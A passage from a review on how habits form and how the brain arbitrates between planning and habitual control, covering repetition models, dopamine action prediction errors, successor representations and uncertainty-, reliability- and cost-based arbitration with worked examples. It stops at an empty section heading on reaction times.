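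The strength of this objection depends on how fast cached values change. Five presses without food reduce a value of 0.99 to 0.03 if the learning rate is 0.5, but only to 0.77 if it is 0.05. A model-free learner with a low learning rate would also keep pressing for a while, so persistence alone cannot decide between the theories.

In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Many psychologists, from William James on, have held that habits form through repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded. If they are right, habits may not require reinforcement learning.

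### Habit strength from repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned this older view into a mathematical model. In Collingwood's account of it, each action has a habit strength, H, in each situation. The strength changes after every choice:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α_H[x(a) − H(s,a)]

Here x(a) is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action, and α_H is the learning rate for habits. The expression in brackets is the action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the habit system predicted it. The equation has no term for reward.

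Suppose the strength of pressing starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The strength is 0.10 after one press, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty, whether or not any press brought food. Each time the rat does something else in the same situation, the strength falls by a tenth of its current value. In the long run, the strength settles near the proportion of times the rat presses in that situation.

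This process can't find food by itself, because it only copies what the animal already does. So the model also has a goal-directed controller that learns how much of each kind of reward an action brings, which lets it adjust to hunger and fullness. This controller guides the animal's early choices, and the habit system gradually learns to repeat them.

A third component, the arbiter, weights the two controllers by calculating two quantities:

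g = √(Σₐ π(a)[Q(a) − Q̄]²)

h = √(Σₐ [H(a) − H̄]²)

The first, g, measures how much the reward depends on what the animal does. Q(a) is the goal-directed value of an action, π(a) is the probability that the animal takes it, and Q̄ is the average value weighted by those probabilities. The second, h, measures how much the actions differ in habit strength, and H̄ is their average strength. These quantities determine the weight of the habit system, w, and the overall drive towards each action:

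w = 1 / (1 + e^(k_g·g − k_h·h − k₀))

drive(a) = w·β_H·H(a) + (1 − w)·β_G·Q(a)

The constants k_g and k_h set how strongly each quantity affects the weight, and k₀ is a fixed bias towards habit. The constants β_H and β_G scale the two controllers. The habit system gains weight when one action is much more habitual than the others and loses weight when the choice of action makes a large difference to reward.

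Suppose a rat can press a lever, which is worth 1, or groom, which is worth 0. Early in training it presses half the time and has no habits. After long training it presses nine times in ten. In the table, k_g and k_h are 5, k₀ is 0, and both β constants are 1.

| Quantity | Early in training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Habit strength of pressing and grooming | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Dependence of reward on action, g | 0.50 | 0.30 |
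| Difference in habit strength, h | 0 | 0.57 |
| Weight of habit, w | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Weight of habit once food is worthless | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Drive to press and to groom once food is worthless | 0 and 0 | 0.85 and 0.09 |

Once the food is worthless, a rat with little training has no reason to press, but a rat with long training still has a strong drive to do so. In this example g falls with practice, even though each press brings as much food as before, because the rat hardly ever does anything else. Perez and Dickinson's theory also attributes habits to regular behaviour, but it explains the link through the correlation between rates of pressing and reward.

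Miller and colleagues report that their model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation, as well as the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. The schedule effect fits the role of g, because pressing faster on an interval schedule brings little extra food, so g is low and habit has more weight.

### Predictions that separate the theories

A larger reward raises a cached value directly, but in the repetition model it strengthens a habit only if it makes the animal repeat the action more often. In this model, an action that has never brought a reward can also become a habit. Miller and colleagues also treat perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices, as a product of the habit system.

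To test the role of repetition, researchers have to vary how often people act without also varying what they earn. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes two new tasks that do this. People formed stronger habits for the responses they had given more often in training, and the strength of these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit. Wagner and colleagues also found evidence from modelling that habits grew through repetition alone in the experiment that combined a repeating sequence with time pressure, although they treated the whole sequence as one habit.

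These results show that repetition matters when value does not change with it. Cached values may still contribute to a habit, since reward and repetition could both strengthen the same response.

### Dopamine signals for actions

The repetition model needs a teaching signal for errors about actions. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) proposed that some dopamine neurons provide this signal. In this theory, dopamine neurons that serve the goal-directed system signal errors about reward, while those that serve the habit system respond when an animal does something it does not usually do in that situation.

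Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this second signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. To get a reward, they then had to choose the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were low (5–10 kHz) or high (20–40 kHz).

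Mice learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy when researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum, or just the dopamine neurons that project to it. The researchers then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, dopamine mainly followed reward. In the tail, it rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not respond to the tones.

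The signal in the tail of the striatum also changed as an action prediction error should. It shrank as mice learned which way to go after each sound, and changes in speed and turning angle did not explain the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal, because the new sound did not yet predict that movement. In the ventral striatum, the response to the new sound was smaller, as expected for a cue that did not yet predict reward.

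Changing the size of the reward or an action's expected value did not significantly affect dopamine in the tail of the striatum. Both changes affected dopamine in the ventral striatum as expected for a reward prediction error.

The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice left the central port, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. The stimulation did not immediately bias their choices on individual trials, which suggests that the dopamine affected learning and did not directly push the mice to turn. Stimulation when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect.

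Further tests made it unlikely that the stimulation worked as a reward. Mice did not come to prefer a place where they received it, and it did not bias them when they could choose a port freely, whereas stimulating dopamine in the ventral striatum did make them favour the stimulated port. Natural variation in the tail's dopamine was consistent with the stimulation results. After a larger signal, mice were more likely to repeat their choice and followed a more similar path, although these analyses covered only four and six mice.

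Greenstreet and colleagues also simulated a learner that combined reward-based learning with repetition. With repetition alone, the simulated animal chose at random. Together, the two systems learned faster than reward-based learning alone, because repetition reinforced correct choices once they had become common. Experiments in mice matched this order. Switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training but increasingly disrupted choices once accuracy passed about 65%.

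### Limits of the dopamine evidence

The experiments show how repetition can teach an action, but they did not test devaluation, so they do not show that the action became a habit. The suggestion that these links would survive devaluation comes from earlier models.

The location also makes it hard to connect the result to the lesion studies, which associated lever-pressing habits with the dorsolateral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses to reward in the rear of that region, just in front of the tail. They suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may also signal action prediction errors, but they tested this directly only in the tail.

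The selection of animals weakens the claim that the tail does not respond to reward. The researchers excluded eight mice because early recordings showed reward responses, which other laboratories had not found in this region. They examined the brains of six of these mice to confirm that the optical fibres had missed the tail. If any of the excluded recordings did come from the tail, leaving them out would make the region look less sensitive to reward than it is. Dopamine there also responds to threats, so it cannot signal only one kind of error.

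Collingwood fitted several models to the same recordings and found that action prediction errors explained them better than reward prediction errors. This reanalysis supports the original interpretation but does not replicate the experiment. Bogacz, who had proposed the dopamine theory, supervised the work.

### Learning without a cached value

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, asked whether people use cached values even in a simple learning task. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. People learned which of three keys was correct for each picture. They learned two to six pictures at once, saw each one 10 to 15 times, and in most versions always received accurate feedback.

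The number of pictures mattered because working memory, which holds information briefly, has limited room. People could remember almost everything with two pictures, but with six they had to rely more on a slower kind of learning.

Collins examined their mistakes to find out what this slower process learned. Each picture had two wrong keys, so someone who learned from negative feedback should be less likely to press the one they had already tried. People did this with small sets, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, past mistakes no longer reliably affected which wrong key they pressed. In two datasets, mistakes late in learning tended to repeat earlier ones.

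Models that combined working memory with ordinary model-free learning did not reproduce this pattern, even when their model-free part ignored negative feedback. Working memory still helped the simulated people avoid past mistakes, so the models needed another process that favored repeating them. The best model had a habit-like process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key after both correct and incorrect answers.

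Suppose that all three keys start at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1. After a wrong answer, a model-free learner lowers the value of that key to 0.30, while the habit-like process raises its strength to 0.40. The model combines the key preferences from working memory and habit in proportions that depend on the number of pictures, n:

weight of working memory = ρ × min(1, K/n)

K is how many pictures the person can hold in mind, and ρ (rho) sets how much they rely on working memory when it has enough room. For K = 3 and ρ = 0.9, working memory has a weight of 0.9 with two pictures but only 0.45 with six.

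Neither working memory nor the habit-like process could learn the larger sets well alone. But when working memory led a simulated learner to the better option often enough, the habit-like process repeated those choices and came to favour that option. In tasks with only two options, the result can look like model-free learning, which may explain why many earlier experiments seemed to support cached values. The combination of working memory and habit also gave the best fit to data from 34 people who received misleading feedback on some trials.

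Outcomes sometimes affected the habit-like process. In the best model for the datasets with accurate feedback, a wrong answer could strengthen a link less than a correct one did, but never weakened it. A model with all three processes, including model-free learning, also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, but did not fit well enough to justify its extra complexity. Collins therefore does not rule out that cached values contribute, and notes that later tests without feedback have given results consistent with standard reinforcement learning.

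Like the mouse experiment, this study had no devaluation test, and the links formed within a short block of trials. The results are good evidence for a process that repeats past responses, but this process may differ from a habit that forms over days or weeks.

### Storing expected future states

An animal could also store where an action is likely to lead, without storing each step on the way. Peter Dayan introduced this idea, the successor representation, in 1993. For each action, the animal stores how often it expects to visit each future state, with later visits counting for less. It keeps the present worth of those states separately and combines the two when it chooses:

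Q(s,a) = Σⱼ M(s,a,j) R(j)

M(s,a,j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j after action a in state s, and R(j) is the current reward in state j. The value of taking action a in state s is the sum of M(s,a,j)R(j) over all states j, so computing it doesn't require a tree search.

Suppose a rat at the entrance to a maze can turn left, which leads through room A to grain, or right, which leads through room B to sugar. Grain is worth 1 and sugar 0.6. With no discounting, the rat has learned that turning left leads to one visit to grain and none to sugar, and that turning right does the reverse. It turns left because grain is worth more.

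If the rat becomes ill after eating grain elsewhere, the worth of grain falls to 0. The value of turning left falls from 1 to 0 immediately, and the rat turns right.

Suppose instead that grain keeps its value, but an experimenter swaps the connections beyond the two rooms. The rat starts in each room in turn and learns that A now leads to sugar and B to grain. Its predictions for the rooms change, but its prediction for the entrance still links the left passage to grain. The next time it enters the maze, it turns left and reaches the sugar. It has to travel from the entrance again, perhaps several times, before its prediction for the entrance is correct.

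| What the rat uses | Turn after grain loses its value | Turn after the connections change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Right | Right |
| Successor representation | Right | Left |
| Cached value | Left | Left |
| Stimulus-response link | Left | Left |

A successor representation can also become out of date when the animal's own behaviour should change, because its predictions are based on the animal making the same choices later in the route. If a side room that used to be poor becomes the best destination, the stored prediction may give it almost no weight because the rat rarely went there.

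A rat with a successor representation would pass a devaluation test, so it could look goal-directed without doing a tree search. The successor representation is therefore a poor explanation for lever-pressing that continues after devaluation. But it could explain why an animal responds correctly when what it wants changes, then fails to adjust when the route changes. The dopamine errors that Costa and colleagues recorded for neutral cues could help train a successor representation, though they could equally help an animal learn a full model.

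### How a habit is lost

If a habit is a cached value, pressing the lever and receiving worthless pellets should gradually weaken it. In the basic model, doing something else would not change the value of pressing, so the animal could return to pressing if the new action stopped producing reward.

In Miller and colleagues' model, worthless pellets do not directly weaken the habit of pressing, and every further press strengthens it. The habit fades only when the animal does something else in the same situation. With a learning rate of 0.1, grooming ten times instead of pressing would reduce the habit's strength from 0.9 to 0.31. Reward still matters indirectly because it guides the goal-directed controller, which has to choose another action often enough for the habit to fade.

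In Collins's model, making a response changes only the link for that response. Practising a new response would therefore strengthen a competing link without weakening the old one. People who seemed to have changed a habit might still make the old response by mistake.

It is hard to tell from how long a habit lasts whether it stores stimulus-action links or cached values. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that the primate counterpart of the tail of the striatum can retain stimulus-action associations for more than 100 days without reinforcement. Links that need no reward could last this long, but so could cached values that the animal had no occasion to update.

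Some tendencies to repeat a choice disappear much faster. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve programs that predicted people's choices among four options. Two of the programs suggested that even after a long run of the same choice, a single different choice erased the tendency to return to it, and the researchers then found this pattern in the data. Gradual changes in habit strength would not produce such a sudden loss. People may instead retrieve individual memories of what they did in a situation, as *The Law of Recency* proposes, so that the latest response has a large influence. But short runs of repeated choices may not depend on the same memory as long-practised habits.

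To test whether habits are cached values or links that strengthen with repetition, researchers could give two groups the same long training and then change one thing for each. The first group would keep making the old response for a much smaller reward, while the second would practise a new response in the same situation for the original reward. The first group should lose more of the old habit if habits are cached values, and the second should lose more if they are links. A final test with very little time to respond could show which group still prepares the old action.

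## Arbitration by uncertainty and reliability

A habit can favour a different action from the one a planner would choose. An overtrained rat that no longer wants pellets may still have a habit of pressing the lever, even though it knows that pressing brings only pellets. Arbitration determines how much each kind of control influences what the rat does. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain uses whichever controller is likely to be more accurate about the action in question. The paper treats habits as cached values, so its two controllers are a planner and a cache.

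### Measuring uncertainty

An animal has yet to learn an action's true value, so it cannot check its estimates against that value, but it can track how uncertain they are given its experience. In the theory, each controller holds a probability distribution over the possible values of an action. The mean of this distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance, which measures the distribution's spread, is the controller's uncertainty.

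Uncertainty here means not knowing the probability of an outcome, as distinct from the randomness of the outcome itself. Suppose a rat starts with no idea how often a lever delivers a reward, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The variance of its estimate is then about 0.083. After one reward in two presses, the estimate is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05. After 50 rewards in 100 presses, the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance is only about 0.002. The rat now knows the probability much more precisely, though it can predict the outcome of the next press no better than before.

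The controller with the smaller variance supplies the value:

Q(s,a) = mean of Q_plan(s,a), if Var[Q_plan(s,a)] < Var[Q_cache(s,a)]

Q(s,a) = mean of Q_cache(s,a), otherwise

The comparison is separate for each action in each state, so a rat could press the lever out of habit and then push the magazine flap because it wants the food. The more certain estimate can be the lower one. Once each action has a value Q(s,a), the animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where β sets how strongly it favours the best action. Daw and colleagues point out that an average weighted by certainty could replace the all-or-nothing rule.

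### Why the balance changes with training

The planner's estimates are more certain early in training because a single experience updates the value of every action that leads to the food. The cache updates the value of pressing only on a later trial, using an estimate for the magazine that is still uncertain. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, both controllers started with the same uncertainty, and the planner's fell faster.

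Practice does not remove the inaccuracy that pruning introduces into search. Daw and colleagues represented this inaccuracy as extra variance that accumulates with each step of the search, whereas looking up a cached value adds almost none.

If the task never changed, both controllers would eventually have all the evidence they needed. Only the planner's search noise would remain, so the cache would become more certain than the planner about every action. But Daw and colleagues assumed that animals expect the task to change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance. If each trial counts 5% less than the one after it, a thousand trials count only as much as 20 undiscounted ones. Uncertainty therefore levels off above zero, and at a higher level for the cache than for a planner without search noise, because the cache extracts less from the same evidence.

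### Control passing from planner to cache

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Let n be the number of trials of relevant evidence, and d the number of search steps from the action to the food. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food (d = 2), and pushing the flap is one (d = 1).

planner's variance = 0.1/n + 0.004d

cache's variance = 0.2/n

The cache needs twice as much evidence to reach the same certainty, but it has no search noise. Its variance is smaller when 0.1/n is less than 0.004d, that is, when n exceeds 25/d. For the lever, this threshold is 12.5. If each trial counts 5% less than the next, n passes 12.5 on about the twentieth trial and never exceeds 20.

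| Action and stage of training | Planner: value (variance) | Cache: value (variance) | Controller used | Value used after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early (n = 5) | 0.80 (0.028) | 0.60 (0.040) | Planner | 0 |
| Lever, late (n = 20) | 0.90 (0.013) | 0.90 (0.010) | Cache | 0.90 |
| Magazine flap, late (n = 20) | 0.90 (0.009) | 0.90 (0.010) | Planner | 0 |
| One of two levers, late (n = 10) | 0.85 (0.018) | 0.80 (0.020) | Planner | 0 |

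Late in training, both controllers assign pressing a value of 0.90, so switching to the habitual controller does not affect the rat's behaviour until the outcome is devalued.

The planner keeps control of the flap because n never exceeds the threshold of 25. With two levers for two foods, the rat divides its practice between them, so each lever has at most about 10 trials' worth of relevant evidence, below the threshold of 12.5.

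### How well the theory fits the rats

Daw and colleagues' full simulations produced the same pattern over 100 rewarded trials. Devaluation stopped affecting the lever press after long training with one lever, but it still affected magazine entry, and it still affected both actions when two responses earned two foods. The results on long training and on two responses match well-known experiments in rats. The theory also explains why damage to one system leaves the other in control of behaviour, since both always estimate values in parallel.

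The evidence about distance from reward is weaker. After extensive training, the rats in Killcross and Coutureau's experiment still entered the magazine less often when the food had lost its value. But this effect was significant only when the researchers combined the healthy rats with two groups that had lesions, and few other studies have measured magazine entry after overtraining. The experiment in which rats pressed a lever and then pulled a chain also suggests that distance from reward matters.

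Other results are harder for the theory to explain. It implies that dividing practice between two levers should have a similar effect whether or not they produce different foods, yet Holland's rats became insensitive to devaluation when both responses earned the same food. The simulations also consist of separate trials in which the right sequence always earns food, so they cannot explain why ratio and interval schedules differ. But the theory could explain why Hu's rats formed no habit on a schedule with infrequent rewards, even after 1,400 rewards. If evidence loses relevance over time, infrequent rewards never leave much relevant evidence at any one moment.

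The theory has some freedom to fit such results because it does not fix the amount of search noise or how quickly old evidence loses its relevance. In the example, halving the noise would raise the threshold for the lever from 12.5 to 25, and the rat would never form a habit. This could describe the rats that stayed goal-directed through 100 sessions, but only because the noise can be chosen to match their behavior. Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the overall pattern of results and did not fit the model to data from individual animals.

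Daw and colleagues did make some predictions that could count against the theory if they failed. Unexpected changes in a task should favour planning, because less of the earlier evidence is still relevant, while a demanding mental task should discourage it. They also offered a new explanation of incentive learning, in which devaluation affects some actions only if the animal has already experienced the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the animal has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggested that tasting the food makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets the planner take over from the habit system. If they are right, animals whose habit system has been disabled should not need to taste the food first.

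### Reliability from recent errors

Keeping a full probability distribution for every action would itself take a lot of computation. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, studied a less demanding method in people. In their model, the brain tracks each controller's reliability, which is how accurate its recent predictions have been.

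The planner's predictions are about which state comes next. When action a in state s leads to state s′, the state prediction error measures how unexpected s′ was:

SPE = 1 − T(s,a,s′)

T(s,a,s′) is the probability the person assigned to the transition that occurred. The person then raises that probability by a fraction of the error. Someone who expects a transition with a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.1 if it happens and 0.9 if the 10% alternative happens. The model-free controller uses the reward prediction error (RPE), as in ordinary model-free learning.

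To estimate the reliability of the model-free controller, the model keeps a running average, Ω (omega), of the size of this error, ignoring whether it is positive or negative:

Ω ← Ω + η(|RPE| − Ω)

Here η (eta) sets how quickly old errors lose their influence. Reliability is highest when Ω is zero. The model treats any of the planner's state prediction errors below a threshold as zero, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate from recent trials how accurate the planner's predictions are.

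The weight on planning, P, then moves gradually. In discrete steps, the rule is:

P ← P + u(1 − P) − vP

The rate u moves control towards planning, and v moves it towards model-free control. Each rate depends on the reliability of the controller that would lose control:

u = A₁ / (1 + e^(B₁·R_free))

v = A₂ / (1 + e^(B₂·R_plan))

R_free and R_plan are the two reliabilities. The constants A₁ and A₂ set the maximum rates, and B₁ and B₂ set how steeply the rates fall as reliability rises. The model then mixes each action's two values as in the two-step task, with P replacing the fixed weight w.

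Suppose that A₁ and A₂ are 1, B₁ and B₂ are 3, the model-free controller's reliability is 0.8 and the planner's is 0.4. Then u is 0.08, v is 0.23, and P settles at u/(u + v), or 0.26. If the planner's reliability rises to 0.9 and the model-free controller's falls to 0.4, P rises to 0.42 after one step, 0.53 after two and 0.60 after three, and gradually approaches 0.79. In the earlier theory, control would have switched completely as soon as one controller's variance fell below the other's.

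### A task with changing goals

In Lee and colleagues' task, people choose left or right twice in a row and then receive a coloured coin. In some blocks, a coin has value only if it matches the colour of a box on the screen, which changes from trial to trial. This works like repeated outcome devaluation, because a coin that was valuable on one trial may be worthless on the next. In other blocks, every coin keeps its value, so people can do well by repeating choices that were rewarded.

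The transition probabilities also change without warning. In low-uncertainty blocks, each choice leads to one state 90% of the time and to another 10%. In high-uncertainty blocks, the two states are equally likely. Someone who had learned these probabilities perfectly would have an average state prediction error of 0.18 in low-uncertainty blocks (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 0.5 in high-uncertainty blocks. The planner's reliability should therefore fall when the transitions become more random.

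This calculation also shows a difference between the two theories. A planner that had learned for certain that the chances were equal would have no uncertainty in Daw's sense, but its predictions would still be unreliable in Lee's. Low reliability can therefore come from ignorance of the odds or from chance in the outcome. In this task the two usually occur together, because the blocks last only three to seven trials and people have little time to learn the new probabilities.

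Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains during the task. They found signals for the reliability of each controller in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, low on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, and in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the lobe. A review, *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, also describes a region of the anterior cingulate cortex that responded to the difference between the two reliabilities. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline, tracked a weighted average of the planner's values and the model-free values.

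Arbitration seems to work mainly by suppressing habit. When planning should dominate, the inferior lateral region appears to reduce the influence of the posterior putamen, which other scanning studies have linked to habit. If so, the brain would not need a separate mechanism to turn planning on.

In *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) adapted the task so that 15 people had to avoid up to four electric shocks instead of earning money. The participants relied more on planning when they needed a coin of a particular colour and more on model-free learning when any coin would do. They also appeared to switch between the two more readily than the people who had worked for money, but those people did the task in a scanner, which may explain part of the difference.

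### More options and less predictable transitions

Planning should become harder with more options, and people might then rely more on model-free learning. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 24 people, 22 of them in a scanner. The first choice was always between two options, and the second was between two or four. The transition probabilities were again either 90:10 or 50:50. The money value of three coloured tokens changed on every trial, so people had to keep revising their goal.

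The researchers measured how closely each person's choices matched those of an ideal planner who knew the whole task. In simulations, a planning agent scored higher on this measure than a model-free one in all four conditions. The researchers then compared 117 versions of the arbitration model, which differed in how complexity affected control and exploration, and in what the model-free controller learned.

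Complexity raised planning, contrary to the researchers' expectation. In the version that fitted best, it multiplied the rate at which control moved towards planning:

u = A₁z / (1 + e^(B₁·R_free))

The term z is 1 with two options and 2 with four. In the earlier example, where P settled at 0.26, doubling u would raise it to 0.42. More random transitions moved people towards model-free control and tended to cancel the effect of complexity. Kim and colleagues concluded that people plan more when a problem is harder, as long as planning still gives useful predictions, and fall back on model-free control when complexity and uncertainty are both high. This interaction was clear in how well people chose (p < 0.0001) but only just significant in the fitted weights (p = 0.039).

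Daw's theory makes the effect of complexity less surprising. Having four options also makes model-free learning harder, because a person tries each one less often and has less evidence about its value. Rats with two levers may stay goal-directed for the same reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, their experiment does not isolate the effect of harder planning. People may have planned more because their cached values were poor, even if planning had also become more difficult.

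The brain scans again showed reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. These signals were weaker when there were four options, and a model that included complexity explained activity there better than one that used reliability alone.

### Arbitration in obsessive-compulsive disorder

When people with OCD keep responding after devaluation, the cause could be strong habits, weak planning or poor arbitration. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Lee's task and model to separate these possibilities. The study compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people while scanning their brains.

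The patients relied more on model-free control (p = 0.006). According to the model, this was because their planner was more uncertain (p = 0.009). This agrees with the link between compulsivity and weak planning in the two-step task.

The scans also suggested a problem with arbitration. In patients, the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, responded less to the planner's reliability. When people had to redirect their choices towards a specific goal, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was also less closely linked to activity in the putamen in patients than in healthy people. Compulsivity tended to be more severe when this link was weaker, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in severity.

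However, the researchers estimated the planner's uncertainty using a model fitted to people's choices. Both groups faced the same transition probabilities, so any consistent difference in uncertainty between them has to come mostly from the model's fitted settings. A patient who misunderstood the task or was distracted might get the same result. The study also compared the groups at a single time, so the weaker link between the two regions could be a cause or a consequence of compulsions.

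### Model fits and brain signals

Much of the support for reliability-based arbitration comes from comparing how well different models fit people's choices, so it depends on which models are compared. In the OCD study, the arbitration model fit better than planning alone or model-free learning alone. The comparison did not include a mixture of the two with a fixed weight, which might also have fit better than either alone. Showing that people adjust the balance as reliability changes requires a model whose weight varies with reliability to fit better than a fixed-weight mixture.

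The 117 versions that Kim, Park and colleagues compared all mixed planning with model-free learning, so even the best of them could be wrong about the strategies people used. In the best version, the model-free controller kept a separate set of values for each token that could be the most valuable, so a person could change their choices without planning when the goal changed. The behavioural results ruled out a purely model-free strategy, but they don't show how much of people's flexibility came from planning.

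The brain signals have been more consistent. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* applied the same kind of model to scans from 28 people and again linked state prediction errors to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, and reward prediction errors to the ventral striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* studied how people weigh advice against their own experience, and found arbitration signals in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that overlapped with Lee's. According to the review *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning*, this region also helps determine whether people learn gradually or from a single event.

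This overlap could mean that one region arbitrates between many kinds of learning, or that its activity reflects something more general, such as how confident a person is. In both Lee's experiment and the one on complexity, activity there was most closely related to the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable at the time. This quantity is high whenever either controller predicts well, so it does not by itself indicate which should have control.

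### Causal tests

Brain stimulation can show whether a region is necessary for planning. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people's choices more model-free. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

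This is good evidence that the two kinds of control can be separated in people, but it does not identify an arbitrator. The dorsolateral region carries state prediction errors, which the planner needs to learn its model. Disrupting the region may have made the planner worse, and any reasonable method of arbitration would then give more control to model-free learning. Disrupting an arbitrator should instead leave people able to plan but unable to adjust how much they plan when one controller becomes less reliable.

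Lesion studies in monkeys come closer to this kind of test, although they concern a different pair of strategies. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys that chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. The reward depended on the picture in some blocks and on the side in others. The monkeys had to work out which rule applied, and the better option changed partway through each block.

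Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum did worse than healthy ones when the picture mattered, as expected if they had trouble learning about pictures. Monkeys with damage to the amygdala did worse under both rules. The amygdala group did worse than the ventral striatum group when only pictures ever mattered, but better in the picture blocks when either rule could apply. A simple deficit in learning about pictures would not produce this reversal. Woo and colleagues explained it with models that weight each strategy by its reliability, and concluded that the amygdala sets the starting balance between the two strategies and helps to update it.

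The experiment had only four monkeys with amygdala damage and three with ventral striatum damage, and neither strategy required planning. It supports the general idea that the brain can arbitrate between ways of learning, but it does not show that the amygdala arbitrates between planning and habit.

In rats, the infralimbic cortex is another candidate arbitrator. Lesion studies usually treat it as part of the habit system, but Daw and colleagues suggested that it might arbitrate, since it is not part of the classic habit circuit. The effects of damaging or inactivating it fit either role.

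Even if experiments confirmed that the brain has an arbitrator of this kind, it would not explain how habits save effort, because in these models both the planner and the habit system compute their values before the arbitrator compares the two systems.

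## Arbitration by the costs and benefits of deliberation

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected that habits save no time in the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan if the planner has to search before every choice. The theory would then predict that an overtrained rat takes as long to choose as one that has just started training. They cited observations of rats in T-shaped mazes. Early in training, the rats pause at the junction and turn their heads from one arm to the other, but after long training they do this much less often.

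Keramati and colleagues proposed that an animal first estimates whether planning is worth the time. If it is not, the animal acts on its cached values without planning.

### The gain from planning and its cost

In their model, as in Daw's, the habit system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. The animal can use these distributions to estimate what it would gain from planning. Planning helps only if it changes the choice, either because an action that looks inferior is really the best, or because the action that looks best is really worse than the runner-up. Suppose planning would reveal that the true value of action a is q. The gain from finding this out is:

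gain(q) = q − m₁, if a looks inferior and q is above m₁

gain(q) = m₂ − q, if a looks best and q is below m₂

gain(q) = 0, otherwise

Here m₁ is the mean cached value of the action that looks best, and m₂ is that of the runner-up. The animal does not know q before it plans, so it averages the gain over every value q might have:

VPI(a) = Σ P(q) × gain(q)

P(q) is the probability of q according to the habit system. VPI is the value of perfect information, so called because the calculation assumes that planning reveals the exact value.

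An animal that is planning earns nothing in the meantime. Keramati and colleagues therefore set the cost of planning at the reward the animal would normally earn in that time. It should plan about action a when:

VPI(a) > R × D

R is the average reward per second over recent choices, and D is the number of seconds that planning takes.

Suppose option A is worth exactly 5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 7. B's mean value is 4.5, so without planning the animal takes A and gets 5. If it plans, it learns B's value and can take B when it is worth 7 and A otherwise, which raises the expected return from 5 to 6. If planning takes two seconds and the animal normally earns 0.3 a second, it gives up 0.6 by planning, which is less than the expected gain of 1, so it should plan. If it normally earns 0.6 a second, it gives up 1.2 and should act at once.

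| Possible values of B | Gain from planning | Reward rate 0.3 (cost 0.6) | Reward rate 0.6 (cost 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 7 | 1.00 | Plan | Habit |
| 3.5 or 5.5 | 0.25 | Habit | Habit |
| −1 or 4 | 0 | Habit | Habit |

In the second row, B can be only slightly better than A, so the gain from planning is too small to justify it at either rate. In the third row, B's value is as uncertain as in the first, but planning is useless because B can never be better than A.

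Practice makes planning less worthwhile. As the rat learns, the distributions for pressing and for its alternative become narrower and move apart, so planning is less likely to change the choice. The average reward rate also rises, so the rat forgoes more reward for each second it spends planning. In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, planning stopped after about 100 trials. Devaluation reduced pressing immediately after 40 trials, but not after 240.

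The simulated animal with 240 trials of training did adjust later in the extinction test. Without food, the average reward rate fell towards zero, so the animal gave up almost no reward by taking time to plan, and it began to plan again. If an extinction test goes on long enough, overtrained rats should therefore start to hesitate and then press less for the devalued food.

### Evidence from reaction times and reward rates

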